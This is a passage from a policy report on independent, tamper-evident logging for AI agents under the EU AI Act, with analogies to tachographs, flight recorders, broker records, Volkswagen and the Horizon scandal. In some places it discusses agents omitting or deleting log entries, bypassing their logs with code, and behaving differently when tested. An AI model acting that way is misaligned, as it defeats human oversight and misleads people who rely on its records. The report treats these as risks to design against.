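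An entry written before the action shows that the system allowed it, but not that it succeeded. If the mail service then refused the rejection email, the log would need a second entry with the result. The design also stops the agent whenever its log store fails. An employer could tolerate an hour without rejection emails, but a hospital might not accept a patient monitor that stops for this reason.

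#### Operating-system logs

Every program must send requests to the operating system to open files, start other programs or make network connections. A logger at the operating-system level can record those requests regardless of what the harness logs. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the system's kernel. The tool observes an agent's encrypted exchanges with its model and the agent's requests to the operating system, which helps an investigator connect the actions the model requested with those carried out on the machine.

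*Agent-Warden* (2026) uses the same technology to track which processes handled which files. If somebody deleted the sixtieth entry, this record might identify the program that changed the log file, which a mail gateway could not do. But an operating-system log contains little about what actions mean. For example, it may record a connection to a mail server without showing that the message was a rejection. It also covers only the machine on which it runs.

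#### Counterpart records

Mail services, banks and booking systems already keep records for their own purposes. These records are useful because they show the effect of an action, such as a delivered message or a completed payment. They don't cover actions that have no outside effect, such as assigning a score.

A service may also be unable to tell an agent from a person using the same account, which was one of the open doubts about the sixtieth email. Some companies now address this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, cryptographically signs its web requests so that the receiving service can verify that the agent sent them. If mail services kept such signatures, their logs could help separate the agent's messages from a recruiter's.

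The records are more persuasive when they share details. In a hypothetical example from Zhao and colleagues, an authorization server logs a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15. All three entries contain the same recipient and the same hash of the attachment, which the gateway calculated independently. If the attachment had been swapped after the approval, the gateway's hash would differ from the one in the approval entry.

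#### Protected hardware and outside custodians

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash. An outsider can then compare this hash with the hash of a version that experts have examined, a check known as remote attestation. The employer could therefore run the logger on its own premises but could not secretly replace it.

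*Agentic process evidence* mentions a draft specification, TRACE v0.2, that combines such a measurement with the model's identity, the policy in force and a hash of the tool transcript. Attestation identifies the software but does not verify its input, so an unmodified logger will still store the word "sent" if a faulty harness supplies it.

An outside custodian receives entries, or only their hashes, as the agent works. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if it holds only hashes, the parties need to arrange access to the entries separately. A custodian that holds the entries avoids this problem but becomes responsible for the applicants' data.

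### Agents on personal computers

On a personal computer, the agent, its log and the user's private files often share one machine. Pirch and colleagues compare the agent's model to an ordinary user of an operating system, and the harness to the kernel that supervises that user's actions. Conventional systems keep the user and the kernel apart, but many agents do not separate the model from the harness.

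The user can restore the separation with familiar methods, either by running the agent inside a restricted environment and keeping the log outside it, or by letting a separate system account own the log. Either method can protect stored entries from the agent, but not from the user, who normally has full control of the machine. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know what their own agent did. But when a small firm recruits staff from a laptop, the user is also the deployer, so an applicant would need a record from outside the firm, which the firm's email provider probably already has.

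Copying everything from a personal computer to an outsider would be intrusive. A less intrusive arrangement keeps the entries on the machine and regularly sends only their hashes to a custodian. This would limit the owner's ability to rewrite old entries after a complaint.

### Chains of agents from several organisations

Suppose the employer's recruitment agent asks a screening company's agent to verify an applicant's degree, and the screening agent asks the university's agent. Even if all three organisations' logs are accurate, an investigator may be unable to match the university's answer to the applicant's rejection.

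*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes two histories that such a chain produces. The history of authority, which runs from the employer to its agent and on to the others, would show whether anybody had authorised the degree check. The history of information would show whether a wrong date came from the university or from the applicant's CV. The paper also notes that subordinate agents may have their own hidden instructions, memories and login details, so the first agent's log may cover only a small part of the work.

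Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field in each log entry for work passed between agents. When one agent gives work to another, the second agent's entry names the first, states how much authority it received, and contains the hash of the matching entry in the first agent's log. If the agents belong to different organisations, a signed token should confirm that authority. The screening company would then hold the hash of the employer's entry, so the employer could not later change that entry without creating a mismatch.

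Each organisation can then provide evidence of its exchanges with its neighbours. This works less well if one company runs all the agents, or if they share a faulty harness. The organisations must also agree on formats and retention periods. If the university deletes its log after six months and the employer keeps its own for two years, the chain will be incomplete for most of that time.

### AI models that write or review logs

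Logs can be far too long for people to read in full, so organisations increasingly use AI models to review them. Ordinary software is enough for some checks, such as whether an entry names a reviewer or whether two hashes match. Checking whether the agent stayed within its task requires more judgement, and *Agentic process evidence* lists a general language model as the most flexible and most expensive option.

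In that design, the reviewing model leaves the original record unchanged. The system issues a separate signed statement that identifies the model and its version, the policies it applied, the logs it read and its results. Someone else can then repeat the review with another model, which is a sensible precaution because current models often overlook omissions in agent logs.

Using a model to write the log is riskier. If it replaced the day's 259 entries with a summary, the log would contain only one model's description of another's work. A summary can help a busy recruiter, but the original entries should remain available.

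A reviewing model should also be independent of the company that built the recruitment agent. If that company supplies the reviewer too, it influences both how the agent behaves and how that behaviour is judged. Using a model from another developer reduces this dependence, although both models may miss the same problems. People could check a random sample of the reviews, including some that found nothing wrong, to estimate how much the reviewer misses.

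### Delay, storage and privacy

The measured delays, about a millisecond or less per event, would be negligible for an agent that writes 259 entries a day. The added storage is more noticeable, since the outside ledger was nearly three times the size of the logs it checked, but most entries in a hiring system are text, which takes little space.

The overhead of operating-system logging is less clear. *Agent-Warden* lists four sources: running the monitoring code at each event, deciding whether the event is relevant, updating the stored history and passing the result out of the kernel. The monitored program waits during all four steps. Assembling the events into a graph of processes and files happens afterwards but still uses processor time. This work would slow a busy server with millions of file operations more than a recruitment agent.

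Staff time may cost more than any of this. Staff have to connect the systems, investigate mismatches and decide which are harmless. They will soon ignore a check that flags five legitimate emails a day.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets organisations process only the personal data necessary for their purpose and limits how long they may keep it. The July 2026 amendment of the AI Act restates that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. The logging duty therefore does not permit an organisation to copy 200 job applications to a second server and keep them indefinitely.

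Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's internal messages may contain sensitive data even when the agent never shows them to the user. A proxy that saves complete model traffic would collect these messages, along with the recruiters' own remarks. Oswal describes the resulting conflict, in which a log that resists deletion holds the data its owner is under most pressure to limit.

#### Keeping less data in the log

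Oswal's solution is to sort each detail of an action into one of three groups. The system passes on harmless details that a policy needs, such as the number of attachments. It reduces identifying details to a less revealing form. For a rule against emailing outsiders, for example, it passes on the recipient's domain but not the full address. Details that no policy needs, such as the subject line, stay with the customer. Of the 19 fields in Oswal's own examples, 11 pass unchanged, six pass only in reduced form and two stay with the customer. These examples do not come from customers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

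The customer's software also calculates a hash of the complete details before removing anything, and the log stores that hash. An auditor who later obtains the original email can check it against the hash. The company can tighten its privacy rules without invalidating old entries.

Reducing data safely is difficult. An early version of the system was supposed to remove identifiers from file paths, but it left "patient-record-778812" intact because the number was part of a longer name. The developers then dropped the last part of every path. This fixed the leak, but policies could no longer distinguish between files in the same folder.

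Privacy also conflicts with independence, because a server that never receives the email has to accept the hash from the customer's software. If that software hashes the wrong message, the server will store the wrong hash. Oswal acknowledges this and suggests that a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the underlying data, could confirm that the reduced details match the hash. The developers have not built one, partly because it could slow approvals.

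Hashing also does not always make data anonymous. If an action has only a few predictable details, somebody can hash likely combinations until one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value is kept separate from the log. Auditors also need access to the value.

Encryption is another compromise. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every entry can have its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the other 997. This works as long as the operator hands over keys selectively. An authority that obtained the key for a whole batch could read every entry in it.

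#### Trade secrets and concentrated risk

Model traffic can contain a provider's confidential instructions, an employer's selection criteria and the internal methods of other suppliers. In customer support cases, *Agentic process evidence* lets a company leave out session logs that contain a third party's product secrets. An investigator then still has the signed statement summarizing the session, but not the logs needed to check it.

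A custodian could hold such entries in sealed form and release them only to an authority or a court. Article 78 of the AI Act already requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets they receive. But a custodian that served hundreds of employers would attract thieves, and one breach could expose applicants across an industry. This risk is a good reason to leave most content where it is and centralise only hashes.

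### Who could require a second record

Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to a system's intended purpose. Several bodies could interpret this as requiring an independent record for some agents, without any change to the Act.

#### Standards, common specifications and guidelines

A harmonised standard would have the widest effect. Zhao and colleagues propose that guidance recommend a named second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment, and routine comparison of the two records. The second writer would keep only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on access and retention. For the recruitment agent, a standard could require the provider to name the mail gateway in its documentation as the second writer for rejections.

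According to Zhao and colleagues, the international logging standard has been in its final approval stage since 28 August 2026. At this stage, national bodies normally vote on a finished text. The European standard was also under approval in September, but its drafters still had comments from the summer's enquiry to consider, so it may be the easier one to influence. Following the European standard would remain voluntary.

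Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are fallback technical rules. It must first have requested a harmonised standard and not received a satisfactory one, for example because the standards bodies missed the deadline or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time, so the Commission can't use this power for logging if the standards bodies deliver an acceptable logging standard. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which is a firmer obligation than a standard creates.

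Guidelines would be quicker. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue them on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, and the July 2026 amendment added the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Commission could state in them that an agent with write access to its only log does not normally provide appropriate traceability. Guidelines do not bind the courts, but providers and authorities would probably follow them.

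#### Supplier agreements

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its model, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the July 2026 amendment, breaching this duty can lead to a fine.

The provider of the recruitment agent could use such an agreement to obtain the model company's own copies of the agent's calls. These copies would be independent of the harness and, if the two companies are unrelated, of the provider. However, a supplier only has to give the help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. If Article 12 does not already require a second record, a supplier can argue that Article 25(4) does not require it to provide one. Article 25(4) also exempts suppliers of free and open-source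 components other than general-purpose models, and many harnesses are free and open-source.

#### Notified bodies and the AI Office

A notified body that assesses a system can ask the provider for further evidence or tests. For example, it could ask the provider to have the agent send a known number of emails and then compare the log with the deliveries. The July 2026 amendment added a list of technical codes that define which systems a notified body may assess, and one code expressly includes "Agentic AI". This should make it easier to find assessors with relevant expertise, but it doesn't help with the recruitment agent, because that agent's provider carries out its own assessment.

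The AI Office has more direct influence over some agents, including a recruitment agent built by the company that developed its underlying model. If the Office investigates suspected non-compliance, the company can offer commitments, such as keeping a second record and comparing the two each month, and the Office can make them binding. If the company then breaks them, it can face fines and penalty payments for each day of delay. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors. It must publish its commitment decisions, so other companies could learn from one case what it expects. But all this happens only after the Office suspects non-compliance, and it depends on the company making a suitable offer.

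#### Procurement

Without waiting for any of these bodies, an employer can ask a seller three questions: who writes each record, whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it, and which record the agent does not write. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking the last question of sellers who advertise "tamper-proof logs". A public employer can turn these questions into tender requirements if they relate to the purchase and are proportionate to it.

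Large buyers could change the market through their contracts, because a provider that builds a second record for one government can offer it to other customers. But contracts protect the parties who sign them. An employer that doesn't want a complete record of its rejections won't ask for one, and the applicants have no say in the contract.

### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing risks from agents. Neither document is binding, unlike the AI Act. One of the report's ten principles is auditability, which means authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards.

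The guidance is more specific than Article 12 in several respects. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. It also recommends giving users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Deployers should configure logging for their own circumstances and protect it against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer is responsible for keeping the audit trails coherent.

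It goes further than Bindschaedler and colleagues on reasoning traces, which they leave out of their recorder. These traces may help an investigator understand a strange decision, but they also add private data, and the reasons they contain may be wrong.

According to the companion report, regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. Article 12 expressly requires only that logging be automatic. But the guidance is scarcely stricter than the Act about who should write the record. It describes a secured internal log and a user-facing ledger built on top of it. If the sixtieth email is missing from the internal log, it will also be missing from the ledger. Following the guidance would give the employer a better protected and more readable log, but the guidance does not include checking that log against the mail gateway's.

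### Strict and proportionate requirements

A strict rule would require an independent record for every high-risk agent. One argument for it is that the maker of a recruitment agent assesses its own product, and applicants have no practical way to examine the logging. If independent records were optional, careful companies would keep them and careless ones, whose logs most need checking, would not. A uniform rule would also prevent providers from undercutting competitors by omitting the independent record. And because a deployer can give an agent new tools after sale, a provider's assurance that the agent cannot access its log may be out of date within a month.

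However, every additional record creates more personal data to protect, and small companies have fewer people to do it. Article 17(2) already lets providers scale their quality management to their size, as long as it remains rigorous enough for compliance. But a firm's size is a poor guide to the danger of its product, because a five-person company can sell an agent that rejects thousands of applicants.

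It would make more sense to scale the duty to what the agent can do and whom it can harm. Denying an agent write access to its stored log costs little and involves no extra personal data, so there is little reason to exempt anyone. A second record is worth the expense for actions that affect people outside the company, such as rejections and payments, and a corresponding record often already exists. An outside custodian is harder to justify for routine work, but asking for regular hashes of the log would be a modest request where the deployer may later come under suspicion.

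For the recruitment agent, this would mean comparing about 60 emails each day with the gateway's deliveries and the recruiters' approvals, which software could do in seconds. The scores need a different source, such as a proxy that stores the application number, score and time but not the CV. A conventional classifier that returns a score and cannot access its log would need neither the comparison nor the proxy.

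## How other laws protect records from the people and machines they describe

Laws on road transport, aviation, finance and car emissions have dealt with unreliable records for decades. Some of these records describe people who would gain from falsifying them. Others disappear when investigators need them, or come from a machine that behaves differently during a test. British courts have also tried people on the records of a faulty accounting system that the courts presumed was working. Each case shows a protection that could suit Article 12 logs, or a failure that could recur with them.

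### Tachographs in lorries

EU law limits how long lorry and coach drivers may drive without rest. A tachograph in the vehicle records their driving, other work and breaks. A driver may want to get home sooner, and a haulier earns more while the lorry is moving, so both can benefit from a false record. Both also have daily access to the device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) protects tachograph data from the gearbox onwards, where a motion sensor sends a signal to a recording unit. Only approved workshops may install or repair tachographs, and they must seal every connection vulnerable to tampering. Downloaded data carry a digital signature. Workshops inspect each tachograph at least every two years, and the authorities must carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of the workshops each year.

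A national authority approves each tachograph model after a certification body designated by the Commission certifies the model's security. The manufacturer must report any change to the hardware or software before making it. The maker of the recruitment agent, by contrast, assesses its own logging.

The regulation also uses "event" differently from the draft standards for AI. A tachograph "event" is an abnormal operation that may result from a fraud attempt, while a "fault" is one that may result from a malfunction. The device must detect and record both. In the European draft on AI logging, a sign of tampering is one of many events that a provider may choose to log.

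A signature protects a reading only after the unit has received it. Trans.info describes a lorry with a hidden switch wired to its tachograph. When the driver used the switch, the tachograph showed 0 km/h and recorded rest while the lorry was moving. The information was already false when the tachograph recorded it, so nobody had to alter a stored entry or break a signature.

Newer "smart" tachographs therefore use satellite positioning as a second source. They record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the working day, at borders, during loading and unloading, and after every three hours of driving. The satellite signal can also serve as a check on the motion sensor. If the two conflict, roadside officers can read a warning by radio as the lorry passes.

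This remote check is a useful model for limiting surveillance. It cannot lead to an automatic fine, so officers have to stop and examine the lorry before issuing one. They must delete the data within three hours unless it indicates possible manipulation. An employer could compare its agent's log with the mail gateway's in a similar way, keeping the extra details only when the two differ.

The second source has had faults too. Trans.info's *Global connectivity issues with second generation smart tachographs* reports satellite connection errors that made the devices give the wrong locations for vehicles. Researchers or manufacturers have also found security holes in approved models. Trans.info's *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* reports that updates became compulsory for certain devices in July and September 2026, and that hauliers object to paying for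 one manufacturer's update.

People still manipulate tachographs despite these protections. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* lists manipulation among the offences that inspectors found during a coordinated week of checks, in which they used remote readers to choose which lorries to inspect. The Leader's *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena* (2026) reports that Spanish police arrested two drivers in November 2026 on suspicion of falsifying records. Trans.info's *Two years in prison and multimillion confiscation for tachograph tampering* reports that a Belgian court has imprisoned two men for supplying equipment and software to falsify driving records, ten years after a chance police stop. These cases show that the protections can fail, but not how much more fraud there would be without them.

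The United States is a partial comparison, because makers of electronic logging devices for lorries certify their own products there. Lockridge (2026) reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* that 133 devices came off the federal register on 12 November 2026, the most ever at one time. The regulator had revoked 121, and suppliers withdrew the other 12. According to the regulator, some suppliers let hauliers phone a support line to have driving time erased and false rest periods created while the lorry was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during roadside inspections.

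CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that, in an earlier case, drivers at a 200-lorry fleet gave sworn statements about an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. The main American haulage association now wants outside certification. In the European cases, people attached something to an approved device or attacked it, whereas the American allegations concern the suppliers of the loggers. Outside approval before sale is a sensible answer to a dishonest supplier, but it does much less to stop a driver from using a switch to tamper with an approved device.

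### Flight recorders

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores readings such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores conversations, radio calls and other sounds. Their memory must survive severe impacts and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, because an accident can destroy the evidence of what caused it. Manufacturers usually install the recorders near the tail, away from the crew and from the part of the aircraft that often hits the ground first.

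Pilots have reasons to dislike a recording of their mistakes, but they cannot edit parts of it. They can switch off the cockpit voice recorder, and some models have an erase button that works only on the ground. Switching the recorder off after an incident can be the right thing to do, because it stops new sound from replacing the old.

Investigators have lost a good deal of evidence to overwriting. The cockpit voice recorder keeps only the most recent sound, originally 30 minutes and later two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had recorded over the relevant conversation.

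The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) reports that American investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which cockpit recordings were overwritten, and that at least 14 more followed. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, now requires new aircraft to keep 25 hours of sound, with later starting dates for smaller aircraft. A 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Europe has required 25 hours on large new aircraft since 2021.

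A recorder can also stop too early. In December 2024, a Jeju Air aircraft lost electrical power and both its recorders stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan, South Korea. Newer voice recorders have a battery for this reason. Harnesses have a similar weakness if the fault that disrupts the agent also disrupts its logger.

Pilots' unions objected to the longer recordings because they feared that crews would speak less openly and that employers or prosecutors would use conversations from unrelated flights. The FAA may not use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but this ban does not apply to an airline that gets its recorder back. Recruiters whose notes go into an agent's log may have the same worry. They will probably write fewer notes, and be less candid in them, if their employer can search the notes for reasons to discipline them.

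### Unalterable storage for brokers

In finance, the supervised firm usually keeps its own records, and a firm that has misled a customer may want to change or delete them. From 1997, Rule 17a-4 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, required broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) with electronic records to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

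Many firms disliked this because their working systems change constantly, so they had to keep a separate unalterable copy. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 added an alternative. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains that a firm may now use a system that allows changes, but the system must be able to re-create the original record and must keep an audit trail of each change and deletion, including when it took place.

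If someone changed a score from 71 to 41, such an audit trail would keep both numbers, whereas a hash chain with an outside checkpoint would show only that something had changed.

However, the requirement covers only the final version of a record. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of a firm's daily list of purchases and sales, where the audit trail must cover the list but not every update during the day. Under a similar rule for hiring, an agent that revised a score before the end of the day might not have to keep the original score, even though earlier versions may be the most informative part of an AI system's records.

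The amendment also changed who can promise regulators access to the records. Previously, a broker-dealer had to employ a third party that could download its records and had made this promise (Davis Polk, 2022). Now one of the firm's own executives can take on this responsibility instead, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*. An executive who has signed such an undertaking has a personal reason to cooperate, but is less independent of the firm than an outsider.

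In the largest known failure under these rules, staff at major banks discussed business in text messages on their own phones, and the messages never reached the firms' archives. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms for this. Unalterable storage could not protect messages that were never stored, just as a hash chain cannot protect an email that was never logged.

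### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The record in the Volkswagen case was a laboratory result. Before selling a car, a manufacturer has to show that the car's exhaust meets legal limits. The car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, and the instruments measured their exhaust correctly.

The engine software recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully on the rollers but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The test record was true, but it described only how the car behaved under test. The record of an agent that behaves well only in tests has the same limitation.

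Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their 2014 report gives these results for nitrogen oxides, relative to the US limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

| Car | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|
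| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on one hilly route |

The BMW result made it unlikely that faulty instruments or road driving in general explained the difference. Establishing the cause still took well over a year. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its next models without an explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency then said the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used in the deception.

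The road measurements, like a reconciliation of two logs, exposed a mismatch but not the reason for it. The regulators got the reason because they could withhold something the company needed. An authority that finds an unexplained gap in an agent's log may need similar leverage.

EU law now requires on-road tests with portable instruments as well as laboratory tests. The Commission began work on the on-road tests in 2011, before the scandal, because several studies had found higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. They became compulsory for new models in September 2017. At first, a car on the road could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Later rules cut this to 1.43 times and then 1.1 times, leaving a margin for measurement error.

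On-road tests are harder for software to recognise because traffic, routes and weather vary. But they follow rules about trip length, temperature and altitude, so software could in principle learn to detect them. This is a more serious concern for AI because language models often recognise tests meant to look real. Measurements from ordinary use are safer because there is no separate test to detect.

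### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, recorded transactions in local branches and calculated how much cash each branch should hold. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran many of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. If a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, either money was missing or Horizon's figure was wrong.

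Courts repeatedly accepted the total. According to Mayer Brown (2025), they reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on Horizon evidence. They had convicted only 90 in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was introduced in 1996. The annual average rose from about eight to more than 50, which should have prompted questions about the software.

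In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, the system's supplier, could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had therefore prosecuted subpostmasters using records that they could not control but its supplier could. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing hundreds of the convictions.

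#### From section 69 to the presumption

English law once required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system had been working properly. Gazette.ie's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that this rule came from section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on technical requirements, according to the Law Society Gazette. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act that took effect in 2000.

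An older, judge-made presumption then applied. Courts assume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. Subpostmasters struggled to produce it. They could deny taking the money, but they could not identify the faulty code because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports and the detailed transaction data.

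There are practical reasons for a presumption, since computer evidence appears in many criminal cases, often without any dispute about the computer. According to Gazette.ie, the ministry responsible for the courts has warned that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down. The Law Commission also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrongly entered data. Horizon's errors could be neither, since a false balance looked like any other. The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on incorrect conclusions from the start.

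Keeping section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. A Post Office manager might have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith. The section required somebody to vouch for the computer but did not require an independent record or disclosure of known faults.

#### Reform since 2025

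In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice accepts that the presumption proved flawed in the Horizon scandal. In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on changing it. Mayer Brown reports that the ministry's proposals would keep the presumption, at least for some evidence. The ministry's page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) lists the request for views as closed and attributes it to the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. As of early December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have replaced the presumption.

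PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed one of the more detailed alternatives. It would move the burden of proof to the prosecution and its experts, and set separate tiers of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated tools and regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

An agent's log would be hard to place in these tiers because the harness follows fixed rules but also saves sentences written by the model, which is a complex probabilistic system. A court would have to classify the entries separately.

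### Presumptions against the party with the evidence

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive takes almost the opposite approach to Horizon's presumption. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, expressly including software, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive accounts for the fact that the manufacturer often holds the evidence.

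A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that protect against the kind of harm the claimant suffered. An example in the directive's preamble that bears directly on Article 12 is a product without the means to log information about its operation, where EU or national law requires them. In especially complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties despite disclosure may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

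If comparable rules had governed the Horizon trials, the Post Office's failure to disclose known errors would have counted against it. The comparison is loose, because those trials were criminal and the directive covers civil claims. The directive also covers a narrow range of harm, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so most applicants the recruitment agent rejected could not claim under the directive, although a patient injured by an AI system in a medical device could.

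The disclosure rule works less well against an incomplete log, because a provider that hands over a tidy file with 59 entries has complied. A claimant with other signs of a gap could still argue that the logging was inadequate or that the case is excessively difficult to prove. The rule would be stronger if the law also specified which second record the provider must be able to produce.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

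Several of these cases support a second record for the recruitment agent's emails. A lorry cannot cover 500 kilometres without changing position, and an email cannot reach an applicant without passing through a mail service. In both situations, the action has an effect outside the device that logs it. But these laws could also specify the relevant facts in advance, which is harder for much of an agent's work:

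| What the record describes | What the law or investigator needs to know | Possible outside check |
|---|---|---|
| A lorry driver's day | Driving time, speed and distance | Satellite position |
| A flight | Instrument readings and sounds in the cockpit | Radar and recordings from air traffic control |
| A broker's trade | Security, price, quantity and time | The other party's record |
| A car's exhaust | Grams of each pollutant per kilometre | Portable instruments on the road |
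| A branch's cash | The balance after each transaction | Bank records and customers' receipts |
| The agent's rejection emails | Recipient, content and time | The mail gateway |
| The agent's scores | The score, what led to it and whether it was justified | A copy of the model's traffic for the score, but no simple check for the rest |

Physical limits also help investigators spot false driving records. Some of the American logs showed lorries travelling at up to 130 miles per hour, which an inspector can recognise as impossible without any other source. But scores of 41 and 71 are both possible for the same application, so checking whether a score is plausible gives an investigator little help.

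The likely source of a false record also differs. Most of these laws guard against ordinary faults or people with a motive to falsify records. Prison and fines can deter a driver or a dealer in manipulation equipment, but with an AI agent they can deter only the companies responsible for it. Police can also find the wiring of a driver's hidden switch and trace its supplier, whereas an agent that can run code can write a program that bypasses its log and delete the program within hours.

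The Volkswagen case is closest to the AI case because the car itself behaved differently under test. But engineers had written the software to do this, so investigators could examine the code and question the people involved. If a model has learned in training to act differently in tests, there may be no line of code that contains the rule and nobody at the company who knows about it.

Type approval would be difficult to copy in full. A tachograph design can stay on sale for years with few changes, while an agent's provider may replace its AI model several times a year. If an authority had to approve every new version before release, providers would have to delay fixes as well as new features. It would be more practical to approve the logger separately and require new tests only when a change affects what the logger can observe or what the agent can access.

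A proxy can copy all the text that an AI model receives, which makes AI systems easier to record in this respect than drivers or pilots, whose perceptions nobody can copy in full. For the recruitment agent's scores, these copies and reruns of the model would have to take the place of the satellite or the portable exhaust instrument.
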